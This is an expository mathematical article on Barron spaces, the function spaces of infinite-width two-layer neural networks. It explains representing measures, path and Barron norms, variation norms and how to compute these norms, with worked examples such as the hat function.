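# Barron spaces: infinite-width neural networks as integrals over neurons, and the norms that measure them

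## What does it mean to write a neural network as an integral over neurons?

A Barron space is a set of functions that very wide neural networks can represent without very large weights. Barron spaces are studied in approximation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well combinations of simple functions reproduce complicated ones. Here the simple functions are artificial neurons, and each network has one layer of neurons that acts on the input and a second layer that adds up the neurons' outputs.

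A neuron takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and computes a·σ(w·x + b). It multiplies each number in x by the matching inner weight in w, adds up the products and a bias b, applies a fixed one-variable function σ called the activation function, and multiplies the result by an outer weight a. Most of the theory concerns the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A two-layer network of width m is a sum of m such neurons.

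With a single input number x, three ReLU neurons give

f(x) = σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − 1).

At x = 0.5 the three terms are 1.5, −1 and 0, so f(0.5) = 0.5. At x = 3 they are 4, −6 and 2, so f(3) = 0. The graph is a hat that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1, and is 0 everywhere else.

Under mild conditions on σ, wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as one likes. Weinan E and Stephan Wojtowytsch point out in *Representation Formulas and Pointwise Properties for Barron Functions* (2021) that this guarantee has little practical force, because the number of neurons generally grows like ε^(−d), where ε is the permitted error and d is the input dimension. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is around ten billion neurons. In 1993 the statistician Andrew Barron found a large class of functions for which on the order of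 ε^(−2) neurons are enough in any dimension, or about a hundred in the same example, times a constant that depends on the function. The outer weights in these networks also stay bounded on average, however many neurons there are. It therefore makes sense to let the width go to infinity and keep track of only the weights.

### From a sum to an integral

To take that limit it helps to write the network as an average. Multiply every outer weight by m, divide the whole sum by m, and the function stays the same:

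f(x) = (1/m) Σ aᵢ·σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

In this form the hat has outer weights 3, −6 and 3, and each neuron counts for one third. Now picture the space of all possible neurons, where each point is a triple (a, w, b), and put a mass of 1/m on each of the m points that the network uses. A measure is a rule that assigns a mass to every region of a space, and a probability measure is one whose total mass is 1. The m point masses together form the empirical measure of the network, written πₘ. Integrating against a measure means multiplying the value at each place by the mass there and adding up, so the average above is the same thing as

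f(x) = ∫ a·σ(w·x + b) dπₘ(a, w, b).

So far only the notation has changed. The extension to infinite width, which E and Wojtowytsch describe as natural, allows any probability measure π in place of πₘ, including one spread over a continuum of neurons.

An integral over neurons can exactly represent some functions that no finite ReLU network can, such as x² on the interval from 0 to 1. Let every neuron have a = 2 and w = 1, and let its bias be −t, with t spread evenly between 0 and 1. The integral is 2∫σ(x − t) dt, which equals x² because σ(x − t) is zero once t exceeds x. A finite ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it can only approximate x². For example, averaging ten neurons with t = 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 gives 0.30 at x = 0.55, where the true value is 0.3025.

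The infinite-width limit is an integral over neurons rather than an infinite series of them. E and Wojtowytsch explain that a series adds more and more terms from a fixed list, as Fourier and power series do, whereas all of a network's neurons can change with its width. They also show that a ReLU series Σ aᵢ·σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) with controlled weights is either affine (a linear function plus a constant) or has a kink somewhere, so it cannot equal x².

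The formula for x² holds only on [0, 1]. The same network outputs 0 for negative x and 2x − 1 for x above 1. Whether a measure represents a given function therefore depends on the domain, and definitions use different domains. E and Wojtowytsch require equality at almost every point under the data distribution, while Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, require it at almost every point of the unit cube.

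### Two kinds of parameter measure

The outer weight a only scales the neuron, while w and b sit inside σ. We can therefore drop a from the list of parameters and fold it into the measure, if we let the measure take negative values.

A signed measure assigns to each region a number that may be positive or negative, like electric charge on a surface. Every signed measure μ can be written in exactly one way as μ⁺ − μ⁻, where the positive part μ⁺ and the negative part μ⁻ occupy separate regions. The total variation of μ is the total mass of |μ| = μ⁺ + μ⁻, which counts all charge as positive. For the hat, the signed measure on (w, b) puts charge 1 at (1, 1), −2 at (1, 0) and 1 at (1, −1), so its total variation is 4. Bach (2014) notes in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* that the total variation of a finite network's measure is the sum of the absolute outer weights,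 which can be small even when the network has many neurons.

We also need the push-forward of a measure along a map Θ from one space to another. It is the measure we get by moving the mass at each point p to Θ(p). Integrating a function g against the push-forward gives the same number as integrating g(Θ(p)) against the original measure. Charges of opposite sign cancel if they land on the same point, so the push-forward can have a smaller total variation than the original. For example, if Θ sends all three neurons of the hat to one point, their charges 1, −2 and 1 sum to zero.

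The passage from a probability measure π on (a, w, b) to a signed measure μ on (w, b) now takes two steps.

1. Multiply the mass at each point by the value of a there. In the hat's averaged form, the neuron with a = −6 and mass 1/3 now has charge −2, and the other two have charge 1 each.
2. Push the result forward along the map (a, w, b) → (w, b), which forgets a.

The charge μ(B) of a region B is then the integral of a with respect to π over all triples (a, w, b) with (w, b) in B. Because σ(w·x + b) does not depend on a, the push-forward rule gives ∫σ(w·x + b) dμ = ∫a·σ(w·x + b) dπ, so μ and π represent the same function.

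The recipe needs the average of |a| under π to be finite. This average can be infinite if the measure puts very large outer weights on very small inner ones, even when the function it represents is well behaved. For ReLU, rescaling the neurons fixes this. Since σ(sz) = s·σ(z) for every s > 0, a neuron of size s = |w| + |b| computes the same function as the neuron (as, w/s, b/s), which has size 1, and E and Wojtowytsch first push the whole measure onto neurons of fixed size. Spek, Heeringa and colleagues (2022), in *Duality for Neural Networks through Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*, handle other activation functions by multiplying the mass by a(1 + |w| + |b|) and dividing each neuron by the same factor. The total variation of their μ then reflects both the size of the neurons and their outer weights.

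To go back from a signed measure μ with nonzero total variation T, we divide |μ| by T to get a probability measure on (w, b), then give each neuron the outer weight T where μ is positive and −T where μ is negative. For the hat, T = 4, so the neurons at (1, 1) and (1, −1) each get probability 1/4 and outer weight 4, and the neuron at (1, 0) gets probability 1/2 and outer weight −4. At x = 0.5 this gives 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5, the correct value. The average of |a| is 4, the same as the total variation.

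The round trip changed the hat's measure from one with equal masses and outer weights 3, −6 and 3 to one with unequal masses and outer weights of ±4. Merging loses information because μ keeps only the net outer weight at each (w, b).

Signed measures make the representation linear, so adding two measures adds their functions, and doubling a measure doubles its function. Adding the parameter lists of two networks does not add their outputs, as Rosasco stresses in *Infinite Width Neural Networks & RKBS*, a set of MIT lecture slides. The linearity in the measure turns the usual training objectives into convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one. Probability measures on (a, w, b) suit the study of training, because gradient descent gradually moves each neuron's parameters, which are the points of the empirical measure. E and Wojtowytsch note that signed measures lose this link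 to training, since many different π give the same μ.

### The representing measure is never unique

E and Wojtowytsch give three ways in which different measures produce the same function.

In the simplest one, the measure π is symmetric under a → −a, meaning that each neuron (a, w, b) comes with an equal mass of (−a, w, b). Their contributions cancel, so the function is zero for any σ. Networks usually start training from random weights drawn from such a symmetric distribution, so in the infinite-width limit the network begins as the zero function even though its weights are far from zero. The same cancellation gives any function a second representation. We can take a measure that represents it, double the outer weights, halve the masses, and assign the remaining half of the probability to a symmetric measure. Using signed measures removes this kind of redundancy, since a symmetric π always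 becomes μ = 0.

A different kind survives the passage. ReLU satisfies z = σ(z) − σ(−z) for every number z. Apply this to each term of the trivial equation (x + α) − x − α = 0 and the result is

σ(x + α) − σ(−x − α) − σ(x) + σ(−x) − σ(α) + σ(−α) = 0.

For α = 1 and x = 2, the left side is 3 − 0 − 2 + 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. The identity gives a signed measure of six point charges at distinct places, with total variation 6, whose function is zero everywhere. Adding any nonzero multiple of this measure to a ReLU representation changes the measure without changing the function.

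Both of these rely on cancellation, and one could hope that a measure without waste would be unique. The last example shows otherwise. For any number z between −1 and 1,

z² = 2∫ [σ(z − t) + σ(−z − t)] dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

On the unit disk, this builds x₁² + x₂² from neurons whose inner weights point in both directions along the two coordinate axes. Every charge is positive, and the total variation is 8. Because x₁² + x₂² is the squared distance from the centre, it does not change when the axes rotate, so any other pair of perpendicular axes gives the same function with entirely different neurons and the same total variation. Averaging over all directions gives a rotationally symmetric measure, also with total variation 8.

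Different measures can represent the same function, so a quantity computed from one of them is not, in general, a property of the function. The standard remedy is to take the smallest value of the quantity over all measures that represent the function, and the Barron norm is defined this way.

### Norms, Banach spaces and embeddings

A norm assigns each function f a nonnegative size ‖f‖. Scaling f by a number c scales its size by |c|, the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes (the triangle inequality), and only the zero function has size zero. A seminorm drops the last condition, so some nonzero functions may have size zero. Total variation is a norm on signed measures, and it also gives a norm on functions. If the neurons range over a bounded set, we can define ‖f‖ as the smallest total variation of any signed measure μ that represents f. The triangle inequality still holds, because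 if μ₁ represents f₁ and μ₂ represents f₂, then μ₁ + μ₂ represents f₁ + f₂, and its total variation is at most the sum of theirs. Bach, following older usage, calls this the variation norm. The Barron norm refines it by also accounting for the size of each neuron.

A Banach space is a vector space with a norm in which every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Finite signed measures form a Banach space under total variation. Treating all measures that represent the same function as one object gives a space of functions. E and Wojtowytsch observe that for ReLU this space is automatically a Banach space, and Lu and Zhang prove the same for general activation functions, using a cost that grows at least as fast as the activation function. The proof requires that a limit of measures representing zero also represents zero, which holds because the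 cost of a measure bounds the values of the function it represents.

That bound is also a simple example of an embedding. *Embeddings between Barron spaces with higher order activation functions* (Heeringa, Spek and colleagues, 2023) defines a space A as embedding into a space B if every function in A is also in B and there is a constant C such that ‖f‖_B ≤ C‖f‖_A for every f in A. If the neurons are ReLUs with |w| + |b| at most 1, and the coordinates of the inputs lie between −1 and 1, each neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1. |f(x)| is then at most the total variation of any measure that represents f, so the variation space embeds into the space of bounded functions with C = 1.

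The reverse inequality fails badly. A sawtooth on the interval from 0 to 1 with 100 teeth, each 0.01 high, is a counterexample. Its slope flips between 2 and −2 at 199 places, a total change of 796. A neuron with |w| + |b| at most 1 cannot change the slope by more than the absolute value of its outer weight, so every representing measure has total variation at least 796. The sawtooth's norm is therefore very different from that of the zero function, although their graphs look almost identical.

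### How the idea developed

Integral formulas for networks are older than the name Barron space. Kainen and Kůrková (2009), in *An Integral Upper Bound for Neural Network Approximation*, trace one line of work to Yoshifusa Ito, who in 1991 wrote functions as integrals over step-function neurons using the Radon transform, which describes a function by its integrals over hyperplanes. Another line comes from the geometry of Banach spaces. Bernard Maurey used a random-sampling argument, printed in 1981, to show that if a function is a limit of weighted averages of elements of a bounded set, then n of those elements are enough to approximate it with a squared error of order 1/n. In 1992 Lee Jones found an iterative algorithm with a slightly weaker bound and suggested applying it to functions that have an integral representation.

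Barron made this integral representation rigorous in 1993. He started from the Fourier formula, which writes a function as an integral over waves, and then replaced the waves with S-shaped neurons. E, Ma and Wu (2021) point out in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models* that the Fourier formula can be read as an infinitely wide network with cosine as its activation function. Barron had defined a variation norm for a special family of building blocks in 1992, and Věra Kůrková extended it to arbitrary families in 1997.

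Machine learning researchers came to the same object through training. In 2005 Yoshua Bengio and co-workers proposed "convex neural networks", which allow infinitely many neurons from the outset and use a penalty on the outer weights to select the few that matter. Bach built on this with signed measures and the variation norm, in a paper first circulated in 2014 and published in a journal in 2017. He showed that fitting n data points under a bound on that norm never takes more than n neurons, even with a continuum to choose from. Finding those neurons is hard, and he left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can do it without needing exponentially many data points.

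E, Ma and Wu introduced the name "Barron space", in Barron's honour, in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2018). Their first definition combined a probability measure on inner weights of size 1 with a function a(w) giving each neuron's outer weight, so it was intermediate between the two kinds of measure described above. The 2021 paper used probability measures on the full triple (a, w, b) instead. For ReLU, its definition and Bach's give the same functions with the same norm.

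The name has caused some confusion because Barron's own papers use a different norm, defined through the Fourier transform. *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) gives the labels now in use, "representational" for the spaces built from integrals over neurons and "spectral" for the Fourier kind. Lu and Zhang's 2026 definition uses a signed measure on (w, b), allows any measurable activation function, and leaves the penalty on large neurons as a separate choice.

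## How do the path norm and the Barron norm measure a function?

Each neuron in a finite ReLU network has a cost, which is the absolute value of its outer weight times its size: |a|(|w| + |b|). The path norm of the network is the sum of these costs,

Σ |aᵢ|(|wᵢ| + |bᵢ|).

For a network of m neurons in averaged form, the path norm averages the neurons' contributions instead of summing them. The result is the same because the outer weights in the averaged form are m times as large. The hat function σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − 1) has path norm 1·2 + 2·1 + 1·2 = 6.

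The path norm has to include the weights of both layers. Rescaling a ReLU neuron, as in the previous section, multiplies w and b by some λ > 0 and divides the outer weight a by λ, which changes neither the neuron's function nor its contribution to the path norm. But a large λ makes the outer weight as small as we like, so if we measured only the outer weights, the infimum over networks representing a function would be zero for every function. Measuring only the inner weights fails in the same way, with λ close to zero.

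Weight decay, the usual penalty on weights in training, penalises the sum of their squares, and it leads to the same kind of penalty on the function. Suppose a neuron has outer weight a, and its inner parameters have Euclidean length s. Then ½(a² + s²) is at least |a|s, with equality when |a| = s, and rescaling can always make the two equal. The hat's middle neuron has a = −2 and s = 1, so ½(a² + s²) is 2.5. Rescaling to a = −√2 and s = √2 reduces this to 2, which equals |a|s. Minimising the sum of squares over all networks that compute a function is therefore the same as minimising the sum of the products. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument with the biases left out of the penalty, and *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) uses it with the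 biases included. The end of this section explains why this difference matters.

### From the path norm to the Barron norm

The path norm depends on a network's parameters, and different parameters can give the same function. The six-neuron network for the zero function in the previous section has path norm 8 when α = 1. Adding its neurons to the hat's three leaves the hat function unchanged but raises the path norm to 14. Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024) stress this dependence on the parameters in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*. It also affects real networks at the start of training. E and Wojtowytsch note that the usual random starting weights give a path norm that grows like √m, and that the symmetric starting distribution from the previous section has a positive path norm.

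The Barron norm removes this dependence by taking the cheapest representation:

‖f‖ = inf ∫ |a|(|w| + |b|) dπ(a, w, b).

The infimum, written inf, is the greatest lower bound, taken here over all probability measures π that represent f on the chosen domain. If the quantity being minimized is infinite for every such measure, the norm is infinite and f lies outside the Barron space. A finite network that represents f corresponds to one of these measures, so the Barron norm of f is at most the network's path norm, which is easy to compute from the weights.

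### The average cost and the largest cost give the same norm

E and colleagues define a family of norms, one for each p from 1 to infinity. The p-norm of f is the infimum of

(∫ [|a|(|w| + |b|)]ᵖ dπ)^(1/p),

and for p = ∞ it is the infimum of the largest cost of any neuron that π uses. The Barron norm above is the case p = 1.

These quantities usually differ for a single measure. In the previous section, converting the hat's representation to a signed measure and back gave three neurons with masses 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and outer weights 4, −4 and 4. Multiplying the absolute value of each outer weight by the norm of that neuron's inner weight and bias gives 8, 4 and 8. Weighted by the masses, these values have average 6 and root mean square √40 ≈ 6.32, and their maximum is 8. By Hölder's inequality, the quantity for any fixed measure never decreases as p grows, so the 1-norm of a function is at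 most its p-norm, and its p-norm is at most its ∞-norm.

For ReLU all of these norms are equal. To prove it, we only need to show that the ∞-norm is at most the 1-norm, which E and colleagues do by moving all the mass to neurons of size 1.

1. Choose any ε > 0 and a measure π that represents f with average cost C less than ‖f‖ + ε.
2. Discard the neurons that cost nothing. They have a = 0, or w = 0 and b = 0, so they output zero everywhere. If nothing is left, f is zero and there is nothing to prove.
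3. Replace each remaining neuron (a, w, b) of size s by (1, w/s, b/s) if a is positive and by (−1, w/s, b/s) if a is negative, and multiply its mass by its cost |a|s. Its contribution stays the same, because |a|s·σ((w·x + b)/s) = |a|σ(w·x + b). The total mass is now C.
4. Divide all masses by C and multiply all outer weights by C. The result is a probability measure on neurons of size 1 with outer weights C and −C, and it still represents f.

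Every neuron now has cost C, so the largest cost is C. The ∞-norm of f is therefore less than ‖f‖ + ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the ∞-norm is at most ‖f‖. For the three neurons with costs 8, 4 and 8, the procedure gives masses of 1/3 each and outer weights 6, −6 and 6 on the neurons (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0) and (1/2, −1/2), so each neuron now has cost 6.

The third step uses the positive homogeneity of ReLU. Without homogeneity, the p-versions can give different spaces, and Lu and Zhang warn that for activations such as tanh, a penalty based on |w| + |b| alone may not give a proper norm. A later section covers those activations.

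The case p = 2 links Barron spaces to kernel methods, which fix the distribution of the inner weights in advance and learn only the outer ones. For one fixed distribution, the functions whose outer weights have a finite mean square form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the type of space that kernel methods use. Because the p-versions are equal, E and colleagues conclude that the Barron space is the union of all these spaces, one for each distribution on neurons of size 1. No single one of these spaces contains the whole Barron space. Bach points out that each neuron has norm at most 1 in the Barron space but generally lies outside the kernel space of any one spread-out distribution.

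### The norm limits how steep a function can be

A function is Lipschitz if there is a limit on how fast it changes, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest such limit. ReLU never changes faster than its input, so between two inputs x and y the output of a neuron changes by at most |a||w·(x − y)|. This is at most |a||w| times the largest difference between matching coordinates of x and y. Integrating over the neurons gives

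|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

The bias cancels in the derivation because it shifts both inputs of the ReLU by the same amount. The bound also implies that a Barron function grows at most linearly.

The norm can be much larger than the Lipschitz constant. It adds up every change of slope, while the Lipschitz constant depends only on the steepest piece, so the sawtooth in the previous section has a large norm and a small Lipschitz constant.

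### Total variation and convex hulls

Bach's F₁ norm is the least total variation from the previous section, taken over signed measures on a fixed compact set of neurons. When these are the neurons with |w| + |b| = 1, the F₁ norm equals the ReLU Barron norm. The third step of the proof above turns any π into a signed measure on this set. Its total variation is at most the average of |a|(|w| + |b|) under π, where a is the outer weight, and can be smaller because positive and negative mass may cancel. Conversely, the recipe in the previous section turns a signed measure with total variation T into a probability measure for which this average is T. The two infima are therefore equal.

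Bach also shows that some measure attains the infimum, because the set of neurons is compact. For ReLU, at least one representation therefore attains the norm, and there may be several. If we allow neurons of size up to 2, every norm halves, because each neuron then needs only half the outer weight. With no limit on size, every norm falls to zero, for the same reason it does when we penalize only the outer weight.

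The variation norm describes the same quantity geometrically. It starts from a set of neurons, often called a dictionary. All combinations Σ aⱼhⱼ of neurons hⱼ with Σ|aⱼ| ≤ 1, together with their limits, form the closed convex hull of the neurons and their negatives. The variation norm of f is the smallest factor by which we must scale this hull for it to contain f. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) builds the same kind of norm for deep networks by using the functions of one layer as the dictionary for the next. For ReLU, this norm equals the path norm.

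A limit of finite networks in the hull might not be an integral against any measure, so the two definitions could disagree. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Characterization of the Variation Spaces Corresponding to Shallow Neural Networks*, prove that they agree whenever the dictionary is compact, meaning that every sequence of neurons in it has a subsequence that converges to a neuron in it. ReLU neurons of size 1 on a bounded domain meet this condition, so the Barron norm, the F₁ norm and the variation norm are equal there.

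Siegel and Xu also give a case where the definitions differ. Let σ be a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and let the dictionary contain neurons with arbitrarily large inner weights. As r grows, σ(rx) approaches a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. The step function is a limit of neurons, so it lies in the hull, but any integral of these smooth neurons against a finite measure is continuous.

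### The hat function on the line and on an interval

In one dimension we can find the Barron norm of simple functions by counting kinks. A neuron with w ≠ 0 has one kink, at t = −b/w, where its slope changes by a|w|, whether the neuron slopes up to the right or to the left. Because |b| = |w||t|, its cost is

|a|(|w| + |b|) = |a||w|(1 + |t|).

A slope change of Δ at the point t therefore costs |Δ|(1 + |t|), and kinks become more expensive further from the origin.

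On the whole line, the slope of the hat changes by 1 at x = −1, by −2 at x = 0 and by 1 at x = 1, and any finite network for the hat must produce these changes. Several neurons may share a kink, but their slope changes must add up to the required one, and using changes of opposite sign only increases the path norm. Slope changes at any other point must cancel, which also increases it. The path norm is therefore at least 1·2 + 2·1 + 1·2 = 6, and the three-neuron network attains this value.

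An infinite network can spread its kinks over a continuum, so it needs a more general argument. For any function f, let

T(f) = 6f(0) − 5f(1) − 5f(−1) + 2f(2) + 2f(−2).

If f is a single neuron whose slope changes by Δ at t, then T(f) = Δ·g(t), where g(t) is 3|t| − 1 for |t| up to 1, 4 − 2|t| for |t| between 1 and 2, and 0 beyond that. Since |g(t)| is at most 1 + |t|, T(f) is at most the neuron's path norm, |Δ|(1 + |t|). This bound also holds for a neuron with w = 0, because it is constant and T is zero for constants. T is linear in f, so T(f) is at most the path norm of any network that represents f, finite or infinite. For the hat, T(f) = 6, so every representation has a path norm of at least 6.

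On the interval [−1, 1] the hat is simply 1 − |x|, because the kinks at −1 and 1 now lie at the ends of the domain. A different network represents it there:

1 − σ(x) − σ(−x).

The constant 1 is the neuron σ(0·x + 1). This neuron and the other two each contribute 1, for a total of 3.

Every representation of the hat has a path norm of at least 3. Each neuron contributes |a||w| + |a||b| to the norm. The slope of the hat drops by 2 across the interval, and one neuron can change the slope by at most |a||w|, so the |a||w| terms add up to at least 2. The value of the hat at 0 is 1, and one neuron contributes aσ(b) there, which is at most |a||b| in absolute value, so the |a||b| terms add up to at least 1. The same argument works when an integral replaces the sum over neurons.

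The Barron norm thus depends on the domain, and it can jump when the domain changes only slightly. On [−R, R] the hat has norm 6 for every R > 1. This follows by replacing the points 2 and −2 in T by R and −R, the coefficient 2 by 2/(R − 1), and the coefficient −5 by −(3 + 2/(R − 1)). However short the flat pieces beyond 1 and −1 are, the slope has to change by 1 at each of these points, and each change adds 2 to the norm. At R = 1 the flat pieces vanish, and the network with the smaller path norm can represent the hat.

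E and Wojtowytsch define the norm relative to a data distribution, but it depends only on the region the data cover. The hat function has norm 3 if the data cover [−1, 1], however unevenly. If a tiny fraction of the data extends the covered interval slightly at both ends, the norm is 6.

The same counting works when the slope changes gradually. The function x² on [0, 1] has slope 2x, which rises at a constant rate of 2. Each small rise at t contributes 1 + t times its size, so the total is ∫ 2(1 + t) dt = 3, with t running from 0 to 1. The infinite network for x² in the previous section has the same total, so the norm of x² on [0, 1] is 3.

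### Which conventions matter

Papers define a neuron's contribution to the norm in different ways. Some of these choices only multiply the norm by a bounded factor, while others change which functions have a finite norm.

Measuring w and b by their Euclidean length instead of the sum of absolute values changes the norm by a factor of at most √(d + 1), so exactly the same functions have finite norm. The sum of the absolute values of n numbers lies between their Euclidean length and √n times that length, and w and b together have d + 1 entries. In one dimension the factor is at most √2. For example, the hat's norm on the whole line is 6 with the sum of absolute values. If each neuron instead contributes |a|√(w² + b²), the norm is √2 + 2 + √2 ≈ 4.83, which lies between 6/√2 ≈ 4.24 and 6.

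Siegel and Xu compare the Barron norm with the variation norm for ReLU neurons whose w has Euclidean length 1 and whose biases lie in a bounded range. Their proof shows that the variation norm is at most a constant times the Barron norm, but the Barron norm can be larger by a factor on the order of √d. For example, if d = 10,000 and every entry of w is 0.01, then w has Euclidean length 1, but the absolute values of its entries add up to 100. This factor matters in high dimensions, where the constants are often the main point of a theorem.

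Neither convention is better in itself, because the norm for w has to match the norm for x. E and Wojtowytsch pair the sum of absolute values for w with the largest absolute coordinate for x, or use the Euclidean length for both. Their results need only |w·x| ≤ |w||x|, which holds for both pairs. In the example, the input whose coordinates are all 1 has w·x = 100, and both pairs give a bound of exactly 100, the first as 100·1 and the second as 1·100.

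Leaving out the bias is a more serious change. The bias-free version, the infimum of ∫|a||w| dπ, is only a seminorm because it is zero for constant functions. Each change in slope contributes its size wherever it occurs, so on the whole line the hat has seminorm 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, in agreement with the formula of Savarese and colleagues. On [−1, 1] the hat equals 1 − σ(x) − σ(−x), where the constant contributes nothing and the other two terms contribute 1 each, for a total of 2. No representation gives a smaller value, since the slope has to drop by 2.

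| How the cost counts w and b | Hat on the whole line | Hat on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 3 |
| Euclidean length | 2 + 2√2 ≈ 4.83 | 3 |
| w only, bias free | 4 | 2 |

The bias-free seminorm does not change when we shift a function. Abrahamsen and Lin (2023), in *Anti-symmetric Barron functions and their approximation with sums of determinants*, call it the translation-invariant Barron norm and present it alongside the ordinary one. It is never larger than the ordinary norm, so an error bound that uses it is at least as strong as the same bound with the ordinary norm. The ordinary norm depends strongly on position. Moving the hat's peak from 0 to 10 puts its kinks at 9, 10 and 11 and raises its ordinary norm on the whole line from 6 to 10 + 22 + 12 = 44, while the bias-free seminorm stays at 4.

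Whether this difference changes the space depends on the domain. On [−R, R], every kink inside the interval has |t| ≤ R, so including the bias multiplies a neuron's contribution by at most 1 + R. Neurons with kinks outside the interval are affine on it, and a few neurons with moderate biases can replace them. Both quantities are therefore finite for the same functions. *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (2023) reports that, on bounded domains in any dimension, the ReLU variation space likewise equals a space whose seminorm ignores biases. Siegel and Xu show that if neither quantity penalizes affine functions, the two match up to constants that do not depend on the dimension. If we add the size of f to the seminorm that ignores biases to make it a full norm, the constants do depend on the dimension.

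On the whole line the two spaces are different. Consider

f(x) = Σ 2^(−k)·σ(x − 2^k), with k = 1, 2, 3, ...

Only finitely many terms are nonzero at any x, so f is well defined. Its norm without the bias is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. With the bias included, the kink at 2^k contributes 2^(−k)(1 + 2^k), which is more than 1, and there are infinitely many kinks, so the Barron norm is infinite. On any bounded interval, f has only finitely many kinks and a finite norm. According to Boursier and Flammarion, a norm that includes the bias is finite in general only if the slope changes shrink fast enough far from the origin.

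Including the bias in the penalty can also change which function a network learns. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 neurons to fit the same ten points, using a lightly weighted penalty that left out the biases. Both reached the minimum penalty of 4.35 but learned different functions. When the penalty does not depend on where the kinks are, a gradual turn adds no more to it than one sharp kink, so many functions share the minimum. Boursier and Flammarion prove that with the Euclidean penalty, which includes the bias, and an unpenalized affine term, the function through n points with the smallest penalty is unique and has at most n − 1 kinks.

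Convexity explains the contrast. We can split a kink at t into two half-size kinks at t − h and t + h without changing the function outside that short stretch. Under the Euclidean norm, a unit slope change at t contributes √(1 + t²), which is strictly convex, so the two halves contribute more than the original kink. Under the sum |w| + |b|, it contributes 1 + |t|, which is linear on either side of 0, so splitting a kink away from 0 adds nothing. Both norms are finite for the same functions, but only the Euclidean norm increases with every such split.

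More generally, a norm can weight a slope change by its position in any way we choose. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted path norm, which multiplies |a||w| by a weight that depends on the neuron's direction and on where it switches on. A constant weight of 1 gives the path norm that leaves out the bias. The paper's weight comes from the training data, and is large for neurons that switch on in the middle of the data and close to zero for neurons that respond to only a few points at the edge.

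Training can limit this weighted norm even without a penalty on the weights. Liang and colleagues bound it for gradient descent with step size η, at any stage where the largest curvature of the training loss is at most 2/η. The norm is then at most 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2L), where L is the training loss and R bounds the length of the inputs. This bound can be weak because neurons at the edge of the data add almost nothing to the norm. For example, if all the data lie on a sphere, some networks fit every training point exactly and still satisfy the curvature condition.

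## Can the norm of a given function be computed?

The Barron norm is an infimum over infinitely many measures, and its definition doesn't provide a way to compute it. Any single representation gives an upper bound, but the matching lower bound for the hat function in the previous section required an argument specific to that function. ReLU allows a more general method, because the function determines nearly everything about the neurons that represent it.

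### One input: the second derivative

The slope of a neuron a·σ(wx + b) jumps by a|w| at its kink, t = −b/w. If we allow derivatives to be measures, the derivative of a jump is a point mass of the same size, so the neuron's second derivative is a point mass a|w| at t. The second derivative of a finite network is a sum of such masses. For the hat, the masses are 1 at −1, −2 at 0 and 1 at 1. The second derivative of an infinite network is a signed measure on the line, which we again write f''.

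The total variation of f'' is the total amount by which the slope of f changes, counting both increases and decreases. Each neuron contributes at most |a||w| to this total, so the bias-free seminorm is at least as large as the total variation. The two are almost equal, and the difference comes from affine functions.

For every t, two neurons with inner weight ±1 have a kink at t: σ(x − t), which is active to the right, and σ(t − x), which is active to the left. Their outer weights must sum to f''(t), but the function does not determine their difference D (right minus left). Since σ(z) = (|z| + z)/2, changing D while holding the sum fixed only adds an affine function. The two weights are (f'' + D)/2 and (f'' − D)/2, and their absolute values add up to the larger of |f''| and |D|.

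Far to the right only the right-facing neurons are active, and far to the left only the left-facing ones. It follows that the total of D has to equal f'(−∞) + f'(+∞), the sum of the slopes at the two ends. While this total is no larger than the total variation of f'', we can spread D so that |D| stays below |f''| everywhere, and it costs nothing. Beyond that point we pay for the excess. The bias-free seminorm on the whole line, with constants free, is therefore

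max( ∫|f''|, |f'(−∞) + f'(+∞)| ),

which is the formula that Savarese and colleagues proved.

The function 3x + |x| has slopes 2 and 4. Its slope changes by only 2, but its end slopes add up to 6, and the network with the smallest seminorm, 4σ(x) − 2σ(−x), has seminorm 6. The boundary term matters only for functions whose slope is never zero. If the slope is zero at some point, each end slope is at most the variation on its side of that point, so their sum cannot exceed the total variation.

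If f is given only on an interval, its extension can bend outside the interval. Let V be the variation of the slope inside and S the sum of the slopes at the two ends. Each unit of bending outside adds 1 to the first quantity in the maximum and can reduce the second by 1, so the seminorm is the larger of V and (V + |S|)/2. For example, the function x on [0, 1] has V = 0 and S = 2, so its seminorm is 1, the same as that of the single neuron σ(x).

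Savarese and colleagues also use the formula to find a function with the smallest norm through given data points. Joining the points with straight lines, with suitable slopes beyond the first and last points, always gives such a function, though others may have the same norm.

### Which functions on an interval have a finite norm

The same idea gives a test for membership in the Barron space, now with biases included. If f on [0, 1] has a second derivative in the sense above, Taylor's formula writes it as a network:

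f(x) = f(0)·σ(1) + f'(0)·σ(x) + ∫ σ(x − t) df''(t).

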